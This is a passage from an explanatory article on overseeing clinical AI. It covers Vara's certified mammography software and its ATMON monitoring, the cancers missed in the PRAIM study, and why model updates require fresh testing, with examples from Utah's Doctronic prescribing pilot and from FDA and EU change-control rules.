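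Vara attributes the certification largely to its monitoring system, ATMON. The company says ATMON tracks each site's operating point, X-ray equipment, software health, and recall and cancer detection rates, and automatically returns the site to full reading by radiologists if a signal goes outside its limits. This fallback requires enough radiologists who are available and have kept up their reading skills. Vara's announcement doesn't give the limits, so outsiders cannot judge how bad a fault would have to be before the system reacted.

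There is less independent evidence. A certifying body assessed the product, but The Next Web notes that Vara has not named that body. The company's main published study, PRAIM, was not fully independent and kept both human readers. The Next Web also found that Vara's documents give two different figures, roughly 50% and more than 60%, for the share of the German screening programme that uses its software. This discrepancy is a reason to want outside confirmation of the company's monitoring data, though it does not show that the product is unsafe.

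In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among examinations tagged normal, about one in every 7,700 of those examinations. If the certified version used the same threshold and nobody read those images, screening would miss cancers like these. The 20 cancers made up only about 1% of those found with AI, so a chart of the detection rate would probably not show the loss. Automatic monitoring can detect a sudden fault, but a screening programme has to decide beforehand whether to accept this steady loss in return for saving radiologists' time.

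The EU's AI Act will require human oversight for medical devices from August 2028. Vara presents ATMON as meeting this requirement, but automatically handing cases back meets only part of it.

### When the model changes

A software update can invalidate the evidence from every earlier stage, because the new version may be better on average and still miss cases that the old one caught. Suppose the old version finds 85 of 100 cancers and the new one finds 88. The new version might detect nine cancers that the old one missed but no longer detect six others, and those six could all be of a kind that the remaining radiologist also tends to miss.

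Before an update goes live, the developer therefore needs to:

- run both versions on the same recent cases and examine every answer that changed;
- reset the threshold, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in the new version;
- repeat the tests for hazardous errors, for each type of equipment and for important groups of patients;
- recalculate any rule for passing cases to people;
- check how staff respond, if the answers or their presentation have changed.

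The new version can then run silently beside the old one before it takes over. A small correction may need only a few days of silent running, while a retrained model may have to go back to full human review. Changes elsewhere in the system can also call for testing, as with the update that caused Waymo's school bus fault.

Utah's pilot of Doctronic's prescribing AI shows how easily an update during a handover can make earlier test results outdated. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors judged it overly cautious. The earlier agreement rate would then no longer describe the system in use. The state says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious. Doctronic also proposes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but nothing in the Utah agreement restarts the count of 250 patients when the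 model changes. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns that companies may make significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first received.

Regulators increasingly let developers seek approval for some changes in advance. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them, what results they must achieve and what risks they could create. If the FDA accepts it, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes that the provider specified at the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do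 not require a new assessment.

Such a plan suits changes like resetting a threshold when a clinic replaces its X-ray machine. The maker can state in advance how many local images it will test and the lowest sensitivity it will accept. A plan for retraining the AI on new data is harder to judge, because nobody can list in advance which answers will change. If the update gives the AI a new job, such as starting prescriptions instead of renewing them, the old evidence is little help in judging the new risks, and the handover has to begin again.
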